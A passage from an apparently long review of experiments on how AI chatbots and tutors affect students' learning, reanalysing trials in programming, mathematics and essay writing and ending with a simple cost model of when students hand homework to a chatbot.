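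People who lose a tool halfway through an experiment may do worse simply because the change disrupts them, and a control group that never had the tool would not face that disruption. In a reading experiment by Liu and colleagues, the AI group answered five questions with GPT-5 available in a sidebar and then took a three-question test without it. The control group had a sidebar of general test-taking tips during the first part, so both groups experienced a change before the test.

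The note-taking trial had no group that only read the passages, so we can't tell whether the chatbot helped at all. Kreijkes and colleagues left out such a group partly because they had too few pupils and partly because they thought it would be too weak a comparison. If pupils who only read the text would have remembered 8 facts out of 20, then the chatbot group's score of 8.83 would mean that the chatbot helped modestly and notes helped more. If they would have remembered 10, the chatbot would have distracted pupils from the text.

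The most useful comparison depends on what students would do without AI. Only about half of the pupils in the English trial said they often or always took notes when reading for schoolwork. The 0.48 SD difference in remembered facts is a reasonable estimate of what those pupils would lose by switching from notes to a chatbot like the one in the trial, but it could greatly overstate the loss for pupils who would otherwise read the passage only once.

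## Experiments on programming and mathematics

Programming and mathematics suit this kind of research because software can time each task and answers are easy to mark. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh and Vassar, 2026), computer science students wrote short programs with either ChatGPT or ordinary web search, then took tests without any tools immediately afterwards and again 48 hours later. The ChatGPT users spent about a third less time and wrote better code, but scored 12 percentage points lower on the first test and 13 points lower on the second. Nearly all of the gap was already there on the first test, so the ChatGPT users had mostly learned less rather than forgotten faster.

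Other trials had different results. Children who learned Python with an AI code generator did at least as well a week later as those who learned without one. The best-known result in this field, a 17% fall in exam scores among Turkish students who had practised with GPT-4, is less certain than most accounts suggest.

### Three programs in C

Bergh and Vassar analysed results for 55 students at an Australian university, nearly all with less than a year's experience with the programming language C. Each student had 30 minutes to complete three unfinished C functions of increasing difficulty. Twenty-nine students could use ChatGPT, and 26 could use Google with its AI features switched off. The students then answered ten open questions about the tasks, and the same questions again two days later. Three markers scored each answer without knowing which tool the student had used.

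| | ChatGPT | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the code | 89% | 69% |
| Quiz, straight after | 41% | 53% |
| Quiz, 48 hours later | 39% | 52% |
| Time on the first task | 4.0 minutes | 3.9 minutes |
| Time on the third and hardest task | 5.9 minutes | 11.4 minutes |
| Time on all three tasks | 16.4 minutes | 24.1 minutes |

The researchers reported the times without testing the differences. Still, the published standard deviations imply a 95% interval of about 3 to 8 minutes for the time saved on the hardest task, so that saving is unlikely to be due to chance.

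The ChatGPT users lost about two points between the two quizzes, and the web-search users lost about one. Bergh and Vassar found no significant difference in forgetting (p = 0.39) and conclude that both groups forgot at the same rate. But there was little forgetting to compare, perhaps because the students had practised recalling the same answers two days earlier. A difference might still appear after a month.

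In the first quiz question, students had to recall a line from a program they had submitted. Straight after the session, 22 of the 26 web-search users recalled it accurately, compared with 14 of the 29 ChatGPT users. That question accounts for roughly a quarter of the gap in quiz scores. On the other nine questions, the ChatGPT users still scored about 10 points lower.

Some of those nine questions also covered details of the submitted programs, and the paper gives no separate score for general programming concepts. A student who pasted in a working function could miss questions about its details yet understand C as well as anyone else. The trial is therefore good evidence that ChatGPT users remembered less about the work they had handed in, but weaker evidence that they knew less about programming.

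Bergh and Vassar did not adjust the quiz scores for study time, because ChatGPT shortened the work. Their result therefore measures the total effect but does not show whether students using ChatGPT learned less per minute. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that they did, if they would have scored more than about 15% on the quiz without doing the tasks. First-year students could well have known that much about general concepts, but not about the details of programs they had yet to write.

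In the ChatGPT group, 15 students pasted in the instructions or starter code and accepted the answer, while 14 wrote code themselves and used ChatGPT to check or debug it. Separate quiz scores for these two subgroups would be useful, but because students chose their own approach, even a large difference could reflect prior differences between the students.

### Children learning Python

An earlier trial, *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (Kazemitabaar, Chow and colleagues, 2023), found no loss of retention. In it, 69 beginners aged 10 to 17 learned Python. The researchers paired children with similar scores on a programming pre-test and randomly chose one from each pair to use Codex, an OpenAI model that turned plain English into code. Codex could solve 41 of the course's 45 code-writing tasks from their descriptions alone.

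The children with Codex spent an average of 210 seconds on each code-writing task and scored 80%, while the others spent 361 seconds and scored 44%. A day after the training ended, the two groups did about equally well at writing code without Codex (61% and 63%). A week later, the Codex group scored 59% and the other group 50%.

The nine-point lead could easily be due to chance, so the trial doesn't show that Codex improved retention. The 95% interval, calculated from the published SDs, runs from about 7 points worse with Codex to 26 points better, which makes a large loss unlikely. A loss as big as the 13 points in the C experiment would fall outside this interval, though the two experiments used different tests.

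The course may have protected the learning of children who used Codex, because after every writing task both groups had to modify a working program without AI. A child who had let Codex write the first program still had to read it closely enough to change it.

The training also took place in seven 90-minute sessions, so children who finished a task early could use the time they saved to practise on the next one. Codex cut the time per task by 42%, and the Codex group got through 91% of the tasks, compared with 79% for the other group. In the C experiment, students who finished early stopped.

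Differences in progress also affected the scoring. In analysing the two tests, Kazemitabaar and colleagues counted a child's answers only on topics that the child had at least half finished during training. Twenty-three of the 33 Codex users completed the last topic, arrays, compared with nine of the 36 others. The Codex group's average therefore probably included more of the hardest questions, so the comparison may understate how well that group did.

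Children who already understood programming seemed to benefit most. Among children who scored in the top half on a pre-test in Scratch, a language made of drag-and-drop blocks, Codex users scored 86% for writing code on the last test, and the others scored 63%. In the bottom half, Codex users scored 34% and the others 36%. The researchers suggest that the stronger children could read the generated code and learn from it. This is plausible, but each of the four groups had only 16 to 18 children, and the researchers made many such comparisons.

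### Professionals learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found that programmers learned less with AI, even though it saved them little time. They randomly assigned 52 programmers to write two short programs with or without an AI assistant. Both programs used Trio, a library of Python code that lets a program do several things at once, which none of the programmers had used before. The assistant, based on GPT-4o, could write the full solution when asked. The programmers had up to 35 minutes and were told to work as fast as they could. They then took a quiz without AI.

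Participants with AI took about 23 minutes and the others about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). On the quiz, the AI group averaged about 50% and the other group about 65%. The 95% interval for the gap is roughly 4 to 27 points.

The gap in quiz scores between the groups with and without AI is usually given as 17%. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, reports averages of 50% with AI and 67% without it in its summary, but its chart shows about 65% for the group without AI. The paper gives a difference of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points, which matches the chart.

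The measured saving was too low because of the 35-minute limit. Four of the 26 programmers without AI had not finished the second task when time ran out, whereas everyone with AI had. If those four had each needed another ten minutes, the average saving would have been about 3.5 minutes instead of 2.

In a pilot with 20 programmers, the AI group was clearly faster. The group without AI had lost time on basic Python syntax unrelated to Trio, so Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints for the main trial. The time AI saves can therefore depend on how much help the comparison group gets.

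Study times were so similar that shorter study can explain little of the quiz gap in the main trial. The AI users probably learned less per minute. Some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant, and the AI users encountered fewer errors in their own code. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, which the other programmers had been forced to practise.

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked. The table shows four of their six groups.

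| How they used AI | Programmers | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Repeatedly asked AI to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The slowest group scored lowest, so spending more time did not guarantee more learning. The programmers who asked only about concepts did as well as the average person without AI and were slightly faster. But these groups are tiny, and nobody assigned people to them. A programmer who was struggling would probably take longer, ask for more fixes and do worse on the quiz whatever tool they had.

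Participants took the quiz minutes after programming, so the trial did not measure retention after a delay. Anthropic acknowledges that the trial does not show whether the immediate gap predicts a difference in longer-term skill.

### Practising mathematics with GPT-4

The experiment most often cited as evidence that AI harms learning took place in a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11 practised mathematics in one of three ways, assigned by classroom. The four 90-minute sessions covered about 15% of the semester's curriculum, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

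One group had only course notes and the textbook. A second also had GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which the researchers had set up with teachers' input to give hints instead of answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine. After practising, everyone took an exam without AI.

KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that students with GPT Base solved 48% more practice problems correctly than students without AI but scored 17% lower on the exam. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127%, and its users did about as well on the exam as students without AI.

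These percentages are easier to interpret as marks out of 100. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the data and reproduced the original estimates for GPT Base, a 13.7-point gain in practice and a 5.4-point loss on the exam. Together with the percentages, these estimates imply the following approximate averages.

| | Practice | Exam |
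|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28 | 32 |
| GPT Base | 42 | 26 |
| GPT Tutor | 65 | 31 |

Students with GPT Tutor scored about 65 in practice, then about 31 on matching problems minutes later.

The lower exam scores with GPT Base are less certain than the practice gains. The data include 2,848 student-session results, but the researchers assigned AI by classroom, and the analysis included only 44 classrooms. Students in the same class share a teacher and a timetable, so their results are not independent. For example, a bad week in one GPT Base class could lower all of its scores.

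The original analysis allowed for this, but the usual correction can understate uncertainty when there are so few classrooms. Six of the 13 classrooms with GPT Base had teachers with no class in either of the other groups, which makes it harder to separate the chatbot's effect from the teacher's. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues applied two methods designed for small numbers of classrooms and got p-values of about 0.11 and 0.10 for the exam loss, instead of the original 0.015. Their 95% interval runs from a loss of 12.4 points to a gain of 1.5. When they stopped adjusting for teachers, the estimated loss fell to 2 points.

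As a share of the average exam score without AI, the interval runs from a fall of about 39% to a rise of about 5%. The 17% figure is therefore much less precise than it looks, though a loss is still more likely than a gain.

The evidence that hints prevented a loss is also limited. GPT Tutor's estimated effect on exam scores is close to zero (−0.4 points), but the interval runs from −4.2 to +3.3, and the lower end would be a fall of about 13%. When Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues compared the two chatbots directly, GPT Tutor users scored 5 points higher on the exam, but that interval also includes zero. The practice gains with both chatbots remained clear under every method.

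The exam took place in the same session as the practice, so it didn't measure what students retained a week or a month later. An early version of *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* states that the sessions reviewed material the course had already covered. The exam therefore measured how much students gained from a short period of revision, on top of what they remembered from earlier lessons.

### Giving up after the AI is gone

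A student who has relied on AI may do worse without it because they missed practice or because they give up sooner. Liu and colleagues tried to measure both effects. In their first experiment, 354 adults recruited online worked through 12 fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with each problem and its solution, so they could get the solution just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve or skip.

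The AI group solved 57% of those last problems and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed people in the control group who couldn't do fractions, while similar people in the AI group could stay in by submitting the chatbot's answers. In all, exclusions removed 26% of the control group and 3% of the AI group.

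That difference could explain the entire result. If the AI group originally had the same share of weak participants as the other group, about 44 of its 185 remaining members would have failed the inclusion test without AI. If those 44 solved none of the last three problems and AI had no effect on anyone, the AI group would have averaged about 56%, almost exactly the average measured.

Liu and colleagues recognised the problem and ran a second experiment with 667 people, in which they decided whom to exclude based on a short pretest taken before anyone had access to AI. The AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the control group 77% (p = 0.019), so the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. The AI group skipped 10% of the problems and the control group 7%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.24).

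In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, the differences were larger. The AI group solved 76% of the final questions and skipped 8%, while the control group solved 89% and skipped 1%. Skipping explains at most about half of the gap in correct answers in either the second or the third experiment, even assuming the AI group would have solved every extra question it skipped. Lack of practice may explain much of the rest, especially in fractions, where people improve by solving problems.

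In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had used the AI mainly to get answers. These participants solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarification and 89% for those who said they hadn't used the AI at all. The control group solved only 77%, although it had no AI help either, so people who ignored the AI were probably better at fractions to begin with. The three pretest problems may have been too easy to reveal this. Differences in prior skill could also affect the comparison between people who sought answers and people who sought hints.

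The researchers also asked the control group not to use AI but couldn't be sure that everyone complied. In two of Shen and Tamkin's online pilots, about 25% to 35% of those who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. Participants in the fraction and reading experiments had little reason to persist, since their pay didn't depend on their answers. A student whose grade is at stake may be less willing to skip a question. The final problems came immediately after participants lost access to the AI, so the experiments don't show whether the effect lasts a few minutes or much longer.

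### Earlier access in a proof course

Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?*, studied a university mathematics course in which students write proofs. They randomly assigned 75 students to get access to two AI tools after the first midterm and 78 to get access only after the second. One tool was a chatbot instructed not to give complete solutions. The other commented on a proof after the student submitted an attempt.

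While only the first group had access to AI, its homework scores were 2.56 points higher, after adjustment for earlier homework. On the second midterm, taken without AI, its scores were 2.47 points lower, after adjustment for the first midterm. The 95% interval for the exam difference runs from 5.60 points lower to 0.66 higher, so the difference was not statistically significant. A moderate loss is possible, but any benefit is probably small.

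This experiment tested earlier access to particular tools, not AI against no AI. Sixteen of the 75 students with early access never used either tool, and students in both groups could use other chatbots for homework. Both facts would tend to make the measured effect smaller than the effect of actually using AI.

After everyone had access, students who sent the chatbot more messages scored lower on the third midterm, by about 3 points for every 100 messages. Chen and colleagues recommend against using an open-ended chatbot as a tutor, partly because they found no such pattern for the tool that required an attempt first. The experiment doesn't fully support that recommendation, because students chose how much to use each tool, and those with less confidence in their ability sent more messages. The researchers adjusted for confidence and earlier grades, but a student who fell behind after the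 second midterm could still have both sent more messages and scored lower because they were behind.

A chatbot can also hold back the answer and still teach badly. In one of the conversations, a student was counting the five-card hands with exactly two jacks. The student chose three different ranks for the other cards, which leaves out hands where two or more of those cards share a rank and gives 84,480 hands instead of 103,776. The chatbot wrongly told the student that the method counted some hands more than once.

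Chen and colleagues describe a similar contrast between assisted and unaided results in a programming trial by Bassner and colleagues. Students had 90 minutes to complete an exercise with ChatGPT, an AI tutor that gave hints, or no AI. Both AI groups did better on the exercise than the group without AI, but neither gained significantly more knowledge.

### Which trials measured both time and retention

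| Trial | Study time | Unaided test |
|---|---|---|
| Bergh and Vassar | Recorded; 32% shorter with AI | Immediately and after 48 hours |
| Kazemitabaar and colleagues | Recorded; 42% shorter per task with AI, in sessions of fixed length | After one day and about a week later |
| Shen and Tamkin | Recorded; no significant difference | Immediately |
| Bastani and colleagues | Sessions of fixed length | Minutes after practice |
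| Liu and colleagues | Not a main outcome | Immediately |
| Chen and colleagues | Not a main outcome | Next midterm, with no fixed delay |

In only two of the six experiments, those by Bergh and Vassar and by Kazemitabaar and colleagues, did researchers record study time and also test students after a fixed delay of at least a day. Children in Kazemitabaar and colleagues' Python course could spend the time they saved on more tasks, so AI may not have shortened their total study time. Bergh and Vassar's C experiment is therefore the only one in which AI clearly shortened total study time and researchers then tested retention. They gave the quiz after two days, and part of it covered the students' own code.

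Barcaui's trial of students preparing talks tested them after a much longer delay, 45 days, but relied on their own reports of how long they spent. A programming or mathematics trial could improve on these trials by logging study time, letting students stop when they finished, and testing them on new problems at the end of the term.

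## When study time is held fixed or the AI is built to teach

Contractor and Reyes tested whether AI changes learning per hour by giving 211 American undergraduates the same 35 minutes to study a new topic, some with AI and some without. Those who could use AI scored 0.28 SD higher on an unaided test immediately afterwards and 0.21 SD higher a week later. An ordinary chatbot can therefore probably raise learning per hour, at least when students are supervised and cannot leave early.

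Some AI tools designed for teaching have also improved learning. In a university physics course, students learned more in less time with an AI tutor than in class. At 19 universities, AI tools that instructors designed for their own courses raised scores on supervised exams by about 0.3 SD. It is less clear whether students who study at home and can stop when they like would benefit as much.

### The same 35 minutes

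Contractor and Reyes ran their experiment at Middlebury, a selective college in Vermont, in spring 2025. Each student got one of three topics at random: blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing method CRISPR. They had up to 35 minutes to read a short introduction, look for more information and write an essay of about 500 words. Students in one room could use any AI tool and had a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o open on their screens. Students in a parallel room could use Google, Wikipedia and the library's website, but no AI.

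Everyone then answered five multiple-choice questions without any tools. About a week later, they took a ten-question test on the same topic and wrote a second essay, again without tools. The students didn't know more tests were coming, and none reported studying the topic in between.

| Outcome | Average without AI | Effect of allowing AI | In SDs | 95% interval (SDs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided test, same day | 56% | +7.2 points | +0.28 | 0.04 to 0.53 |
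| Unaided test, a week later | 50% | +3.9 points | +0.21 | −0.01 to 0.44 |
| First essay, AI allowed | 5.5 out of 10 | +0.45 | +0.34 | 0.05 to 0.64 |
| Second essay, no AI | 4.5 out of 10 | +0.33 | +0.24 | −0.03 to 0.51 |

The intervals follow from the published standard errors. In both tests, the gain was a little under 0.4 of a question.

About 30% of the students who could use the ChatGPT account never did. If having access made no difference to those students, the effect on those who used it was larger, at 0.41 SD on the first test and 0.30 SD on the second.

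### How firm is the gain?

Some of the gain on the first test may come from cheating. Of the students without AI, 1% admitted to using unauthorised help during that test, and AI access raised this share by almost 10 percentage points. When Contractor and Reyes excluded everyone who admitted it, the effect fell from 0.28 to 0.15 SD. They found no cheating in the second session, so the later test is better evidence of learning, although the interval for its effect just includes zero.

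The researchers also assigned AI by room, with two rooms in each of eight time slots, but calculated their standard errors as if the students were independent. As with the classrooms in the Turkish trial, the true confidence intervals may be somewhat wider than those reported. The test results do not depend on any single time slot.

Contractor and Reyes's estimate of the improvement in the first essay rose from 0.17 SD (p = 0.245) in the July 2026 version of their paper to 0.34 SD (p = 0.024) in the October version. The October version doesn't explain the difference, but the essay marks also changed between versions. The average for students without AI fell from 6.2 to 5.5 out of 10, and the October analysis leaves out 23 graders who failed a comprehension check.

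This matters little for learning, because AI wrote part of many of those first essays. The estimate for the second essay, which students wrote alone, rose only from 0.20 to 0.24 SD. The gain on the one-week test fell from 0.27 SD (p = 0.027) to 0.21 SD (p = 0.068). Both results suggest a lasting gain of about 0.2 SD, but neither is conclusive.

### More reading and less writing

Both groups studied for an average of about 32.5 minutes, so any difference in learning came from how they used the time. By their own estimates, students without AI spent 53% of it on writing and 44% on reading and searching. AI access lowered the writing share by 5.3 percentage points (less than two minutes) and raised the reading and searching share by 4.4 points (about a minute and a half).

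This shift is too small to explain a gain of 0.28 SD. Students without AI improved by 1.02 SD over the session and spent about 15 minutes reading and searching. Even if all of their improvement came from those 15 minutes, another minute and a half would have added only about 0.1 SD. But if the true gain on the first test was 0.15 SD, extra reading could account for most of it.

Better explanations are another likely cause. In the chat logs, 56% of the students with access asked ChatGPT to explain something, and 29% had it draft text. Students with access also enjoyed the task more, by 0.58 points on a ten-point scale (p = 0.063), but they didn't rate their own knowledge any higher.

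Students who hadn't had AI guessed that it would have raised their score on the later test by 25.5 percentage points, more than six times the measured effect of 3.9 points. Those who had been allowed AI guessed 3.0 points.

### Tutoring and delegation

Contractor and Reyes explain their results with a model of a student who divides effort between research (reading and searching) and writing. The student learns from both. Writing also produces the essay, which is better the more the student knows about the topic. The student wants to know the topic and get a good mark, but would rather put in less effort.

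A chatbot can tutor a student, who then learns more from the same amount of research and so chooses to do more of it. The student can also have the chatbot write the essay. The student's own work then no longer improves the mark, and the only reason left to work is to learn about the topic. A student who delegates the essay therefore reads less as well as writing less, and benefits less from the tutoring.

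To draw a chart of the model, the researchers set its basic parameters to 1. With those values, a student without AI puts 2 units of effort into research and 3 into writing, and gains 5 units of knowledge. Suppose a chatbot makes research 50% more productive:

- A student who still writes the essay raises research effort to 3 and gains 7.5 units of knowledge.
- A student who delegates the essay cuts research effort to 1.5 and writing effort to 1, and gains only 3.25.

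The chatbot would have to double the productivity of research for the student who delegates to learn as much as a student without AI.

In the model, students are more likely to delegate an essay to a chatbot if it writes well, if they value their free time highly, or if they care little about the topic. To save work, they may even hand in a worse essay than they could have written themselves. Better chatbots could make delegation more or less likely, since they write better essays but may also be better tutors.

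Contractor and Reyes built the model to explain their results, so its agreement with the average gains isn't independent evidence for it. The model also predicts that students who delegate will lose their advantage in essay quality when they have to write without AI.

### Explanations or a finished essay

To check this prediction, a research assistant read the ChatGPT logs and sorted students by how they used it. The table shows the difference, in standard deviations, between each group and all the students who had no AI.

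| How students used ChatGPT | Students | First test | First essay | Test a week later | Essay a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For explanations or feedback | 46 | +0.34 | +0.09 | +0.24 | +0.23 |
| For both | 20 | +0.58 | +0.89 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| To do the work for them | 7 | +0.29 | +1.50 | −0.24 | −0.14 |

The seven students who outsourced the work to AI handed in much better essays than the students without AI, but a week later their unaided essays were no better. An AI detector flagged 86% of the text in their first essays, which probably explains why the advantage disappeared.

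Their results on the later test are much less informative, because the 95% interval runs from about −1.0 to +0.5 SD, which allows for a large loss or a sizeable gain. Students also chose how to use ChatGPT. Before studying, those who outsourced had answered 43% of the questions correctly, while those who asked only for explanations had answered 27% correctly.

How students were sorted is also uncertain. When a language model labelled the same conversations, it put 18 students in the outsourcing group instead of seven. In the July version, which used a language model's labels and included students who had done both, the outsourcing group scored 0.19 SD higher on the later test than students without AI.

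Experiments that randomly steer students towards one kind of use are better evidence. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments. In four, steering students away from copying raised their later unaided scores by 0.13 to 0.78 SD. The largest effect was in a trial by Hou and colleagues, in which 95 undergraduates reviewed construction engineering material. Students who followed a structured set of prompts scored 0.86 SD higher than students who had only the lecture slides, while those who used the same AI without guidance scored only 0.09 SD higher.

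Advice on using AI isn't always enough to improve learning. Franco and colleagues had 572 students at the University of Nottingham study Esperanto for about 35 minutes in a supervised laboratory. Written guidance on using ChatGPT to learn led students to paste in fewer questions but didn't raise their exam scores.

The Nottingham trial is also the clearest counterexample to the gains at Middlebury. With or without guidance, students who had ChatGPT did about as well on the unaided exam as those who could only browse the web (−0.12 and +0.04 SD). The AI users attempted fewer practice questions, and practice may matter more in learning a language than in reading about CRISPR. Ordinary chatbots therefore don't reliably increase how much students learn in a fixed session, and their effect may depend on the type of task.

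Making students wait before they can use AI doesn't necessarily help them learn more. In a trial by Fischer and colleagues, 334 university students in Berlin read excerpts from an economics textbook. Those who could use an AI tutor throughout scored 0.34 SD higher than those with only the textbook. Those who had to read alone for ten minutes before using the tutor scored 0.13 SD higher than the textbook-only group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

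### From homework to tutoring session

Teachers began building such tools soon after ChatGPT appeared. About seven weeks after the release, Robert Bray, who teaches data analytics to business students, gave ChatGPT the hardest exercise from one of his labs. ChatGPT solved it on the first attempt. The year before, around two dozen students had come to his office hours about that exercise.

*A Tutorial on Teaching Data Analytics with Generative AI* (Bray, 2024) recommends turning problem sets into tutoring sessions. A customised chatbot guides the student through the problems, and the student submits a log of the conversation as homework, so the teacher can see how the student reached an answer. Bray reports that the change increased satisfaction, engagement and learning, but he is an instructor describing his own classes, and higher engagement doesn't necessarily mean that students studied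 for longer.

In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, Kestin and colleagues (2025) tested an AI tutor built to teach more rigorously, using a randomized trial in an undergraduate physics course. They compared the tutor with an active-learning class, in which students work on problems instead of mainly listening. According to *AI-supported virtual laboratory for flipped physics learning*, students learned more in less time with the tutor and reported more engagement and motivation.

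Learning per hour therefore rose, and an active-learning class is a more demanding comparison than a lecture. But a class has to move a large group of students at one pace, whereas a student working with a tutor can skip what they already know. Some of the time saved may come from letting students set their own pace, which a good workbook would also allow. The trial also doesn't show how the tutor would compare with ordinary homework.

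### The trial at 19 universities

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of AI tools designed for teaching. The trial covered 7,200 enrolments in 55 classes between spring 2025 and spring 2026, mostly in applied subjects such as statistics, data analysis and business modelling. Instructors designed AI tools for their own courses, and the researchers randomly chose which classes would start using them at once and which would wait a term.

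Of 30 classes that used the tools, 25 had assistants that explained course material or answered questions about deadlines and rules. Nineteen had coaches that asked guiding questions instead of giving answers, and 18 had tutors for practice and exam preparation. In eight classes, students talked to simulated clients, managers or other characters.

Li and colleagues measured learning with supervised, in-person exams where students could not use AI. They compared classes with and without the new tools using difference-in-differences, with earlier terms as the baseline. The tools raised scores by 0.32 SD (95% interval 0.06 to 0.59) in the analysis of individual students' results and by 0.26 SD (0.02 to 0.51) in the analysis of class averages.

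Both intervals come close to zero, so the findings could depend on which classes were included. The researchers left out ten class-terms (one class in one term) because students could have used AI in the exams. They had not planned this rule in advance, but it makes sense. They also left out classes whose instructor, curriculum or exam format had changed.

The trial doesn't show whether students learned more per hour, because Li and colleagues did not measure study time separately. They used whatever record of engagement each class had, such as attendance, completed homework or time on the course website. The combined measure hardly changed (−0.07 SD, interval −0.35 to +0.20), but it largely missed study outside class.

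Students may have scored higher because they practised more. Of 1,414 who described what they liked about the tools, 49% mentioned practice and exam preparation, and another 15% saving time. One student praised the "endless problems". The higher scores could therefore reflect longer study, more learning per hour, or practice that closely resembled the exam.

Students in the classes without the new tools could still use ordinary chatbots on their own. The trial therefore measures the benefit of adding a purpose-built tool. Students with no AI at all might have done better or worse than either group.

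Li and colleagues contrast their study with trials that gave everyone the same tool, and attribute their positive result to instructors' knowledge of their own classes. This explanation is reasonable, but they did not test it by randomly giving some classes a standard tool. They also couldn't tell which kinds of tool worked best. Withholding answers doesn't always raise scores, since a chatbot that gave hints instead of answers in Bastani and colleagues' trial left exam results about the same as no AI.

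### Can the gain survive at home?

The students at Middlebury had little reason to hurry, because they couldn't finish the session until 50 minutes had passed. Most used all 35 minutes of study time. Each correct test answer earned them a ticket in a lottery with $100 prizes, so they had a reason to learn the material as well as write the essay. At home, a student who has AI write an essay can spend the saved time on other things, and the mark usually depends only on the essay.

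The model predicts that more students will delegate under those conditions. A hint of this appeared even in the laboratory, where students who outsourced the work spent 15% less time on it than those who asked for explanations (p = 0.08).

By a rough calculation, students using ChatGPT could study for about 22% less time and still retain as much as students without AI. Students without AI got 31% of the questions right before the session and 50% a week after it, a gain of about 19 points. Using ChatGPT added an estimated 5.5 points, so its users retained about 28% more from the same study time and would need about 78% of that time to match students without AI (1/1.28 ≈ 0.78).

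In the Chinese county, AI users cut their homework time by 30%. Even if they had learned 28% more per hour, as at Middlebury, they would have retained about 10% less (0.7 × 1.28 ≈ 0.90). This assumes that learning is proportional to time and that the two tests were equally hard. The 5.5-point estimate is also uncertain.

The calculation probably overstates the benefit of AI. Most established users in China seem to have had AI do their homework for them, so they are unlikely to have learned more per hour. Those who spent as long on homework as non-users had similar exam scores, which suggests that AI neither helped nor harmed their learning.

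Contractor and Reyes don't conclude that widespread AI use will raise learning overall. Their participants were students at a selective college who read about an unfamiliar topic for half an hour. A student who already knows the basics and needs repeated practice may get less from an explanation.

The trial at 19 universities is closer to ordinary study because it lasted whole terms and students could largely decide how much to use the tools outside class. One instructor observed that some students used them a lot and "the rest used it once". Average exam scores still rose, so tools built to teach can help even when nobody makes students keep studying. But students who wanted a quick answer could open an ordinary chatbot, and the trial doesn't show how often they did.

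A direct test would be to repeat the Middlebury experiment with four groups instead of two. Half the students with AI and half of those without it would have to study for the full 35 minutes, while the others could leave once they handed in the essay. If AI raised scores only among the students who had to stay, the benefit would depend on making students study for the full time.

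## Why text tasks and graphical tasks may respond differently

On ALEKS, students seem to have handed many word problems to chatbots but few graph problems. The most likely reason is that graph problems took more effort to hand over, because students still had to draw the answer with the platform's tools. If so, graph problems were protected mainly by the limits of the chatbots students had between 2022 and 2025, and AI that can operate a web page will remove much of that protection.

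Trials with chess players and puzzle solvers suggest the same thing. People could get help on a visual task by clicking a button, and those with easy access to it tended to improve less. But no trial described here compares a text task with a graphical version of the same task, so the evidence that the two differ is indirect.

### Four explanations and their predictions

Students may use chatbots less for graph problems than for word problems because it takes more effort to enter the problem and transfer the answer back. Chatbots may also make more mistakes with figures than with text, which would give students less reason to use them for graph problems. The plotting tool could matter too, because a student who gets the coordinates from a chatbot still has to place the points, which takes time and may teach something. Or the difference may be unrelated to AI. For example, schools may have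 started teaching word problems differently after 2022.

| Explanation | Study time | Unaided tests |
|---|---|---|
| Effort of transfer | Falls on graph problems once they are easy to hand over | Scores on graph problems then fall too |
| AI errors on figures | Falls on graph problems as AI reads figures better | Scores on graph problems then fall too |
| Using the tool is practice | Falls less on graph problems, because the drawing remains | Students who copy an answer still learn something from drawing it |
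| Difficulty or curriculum | Changes with or without supervision | Scores move the same way with or without supervision |

Difficulty and curriculum don't explain the time data well, since response times on the placement test changed only when nobody was supervising. They remain a possible cause of the lower scores on supervised tests, where the evidence is weaker. Difficulty could also affect how much students gain from using AI, since AI can save more time on a long problem. But the label-shuffling test on the ALEKS data suggests that length is not the main reason text and graphical tasks respond differently.

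The other three explanations can all be true at once, and they are easier to compare if we put them into a single rule.

### A rule for outsourcing

Suppose a student cares only about finishing quickly. The student will outsource a problem if

time to do it alone > transfer + checking + risk of detection

with everything measured in minutes. Transfer is the time it takes to get the problem into the chatbot and the answer back out. Checking includes the time lost when the chatbot is wrong and the student has to start again. The risk of detection is the chance of getting caught multiplied by how much time the student would give up to avoid the consequences.

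In the museum problem from earlier, 14 people pay $88 and the student has to find the number of adults. A graph problem might show a line through (0, 1) and (2, 5) and a marked point at (4, 3), and ask the student to draw the perpendicular line through that point. The displayed line has a slope of 2, so the perpendicular has a slope of −1/2 and also passes through (0, 5).

All the numbers in this table are invented.

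| Minutes | Museum problem | Graph problem | Graph problem, AI reads figures well | Graph problem, AI also draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing it alone | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Transfer | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Checking | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Risk of detection | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Net gain from outsourcing | 4.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Transfer takes 2.5 minutes for the graph problem, with one minute to take a screenshot, upload it and read the reply, and 1.5 minutes to draw the line. Checking takes half a minute, plus another minute on average because the chatbot misreads the figure a quarter of the time and the student then spends four minutes doing the problem alone. The student therefore outsources the museum problem and does the graph problem alone. If the chatbot stops misreading figures, outsourcing the graph problem becomes slightly worthwhile. If it can also draw the line,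 the student saves much more time.

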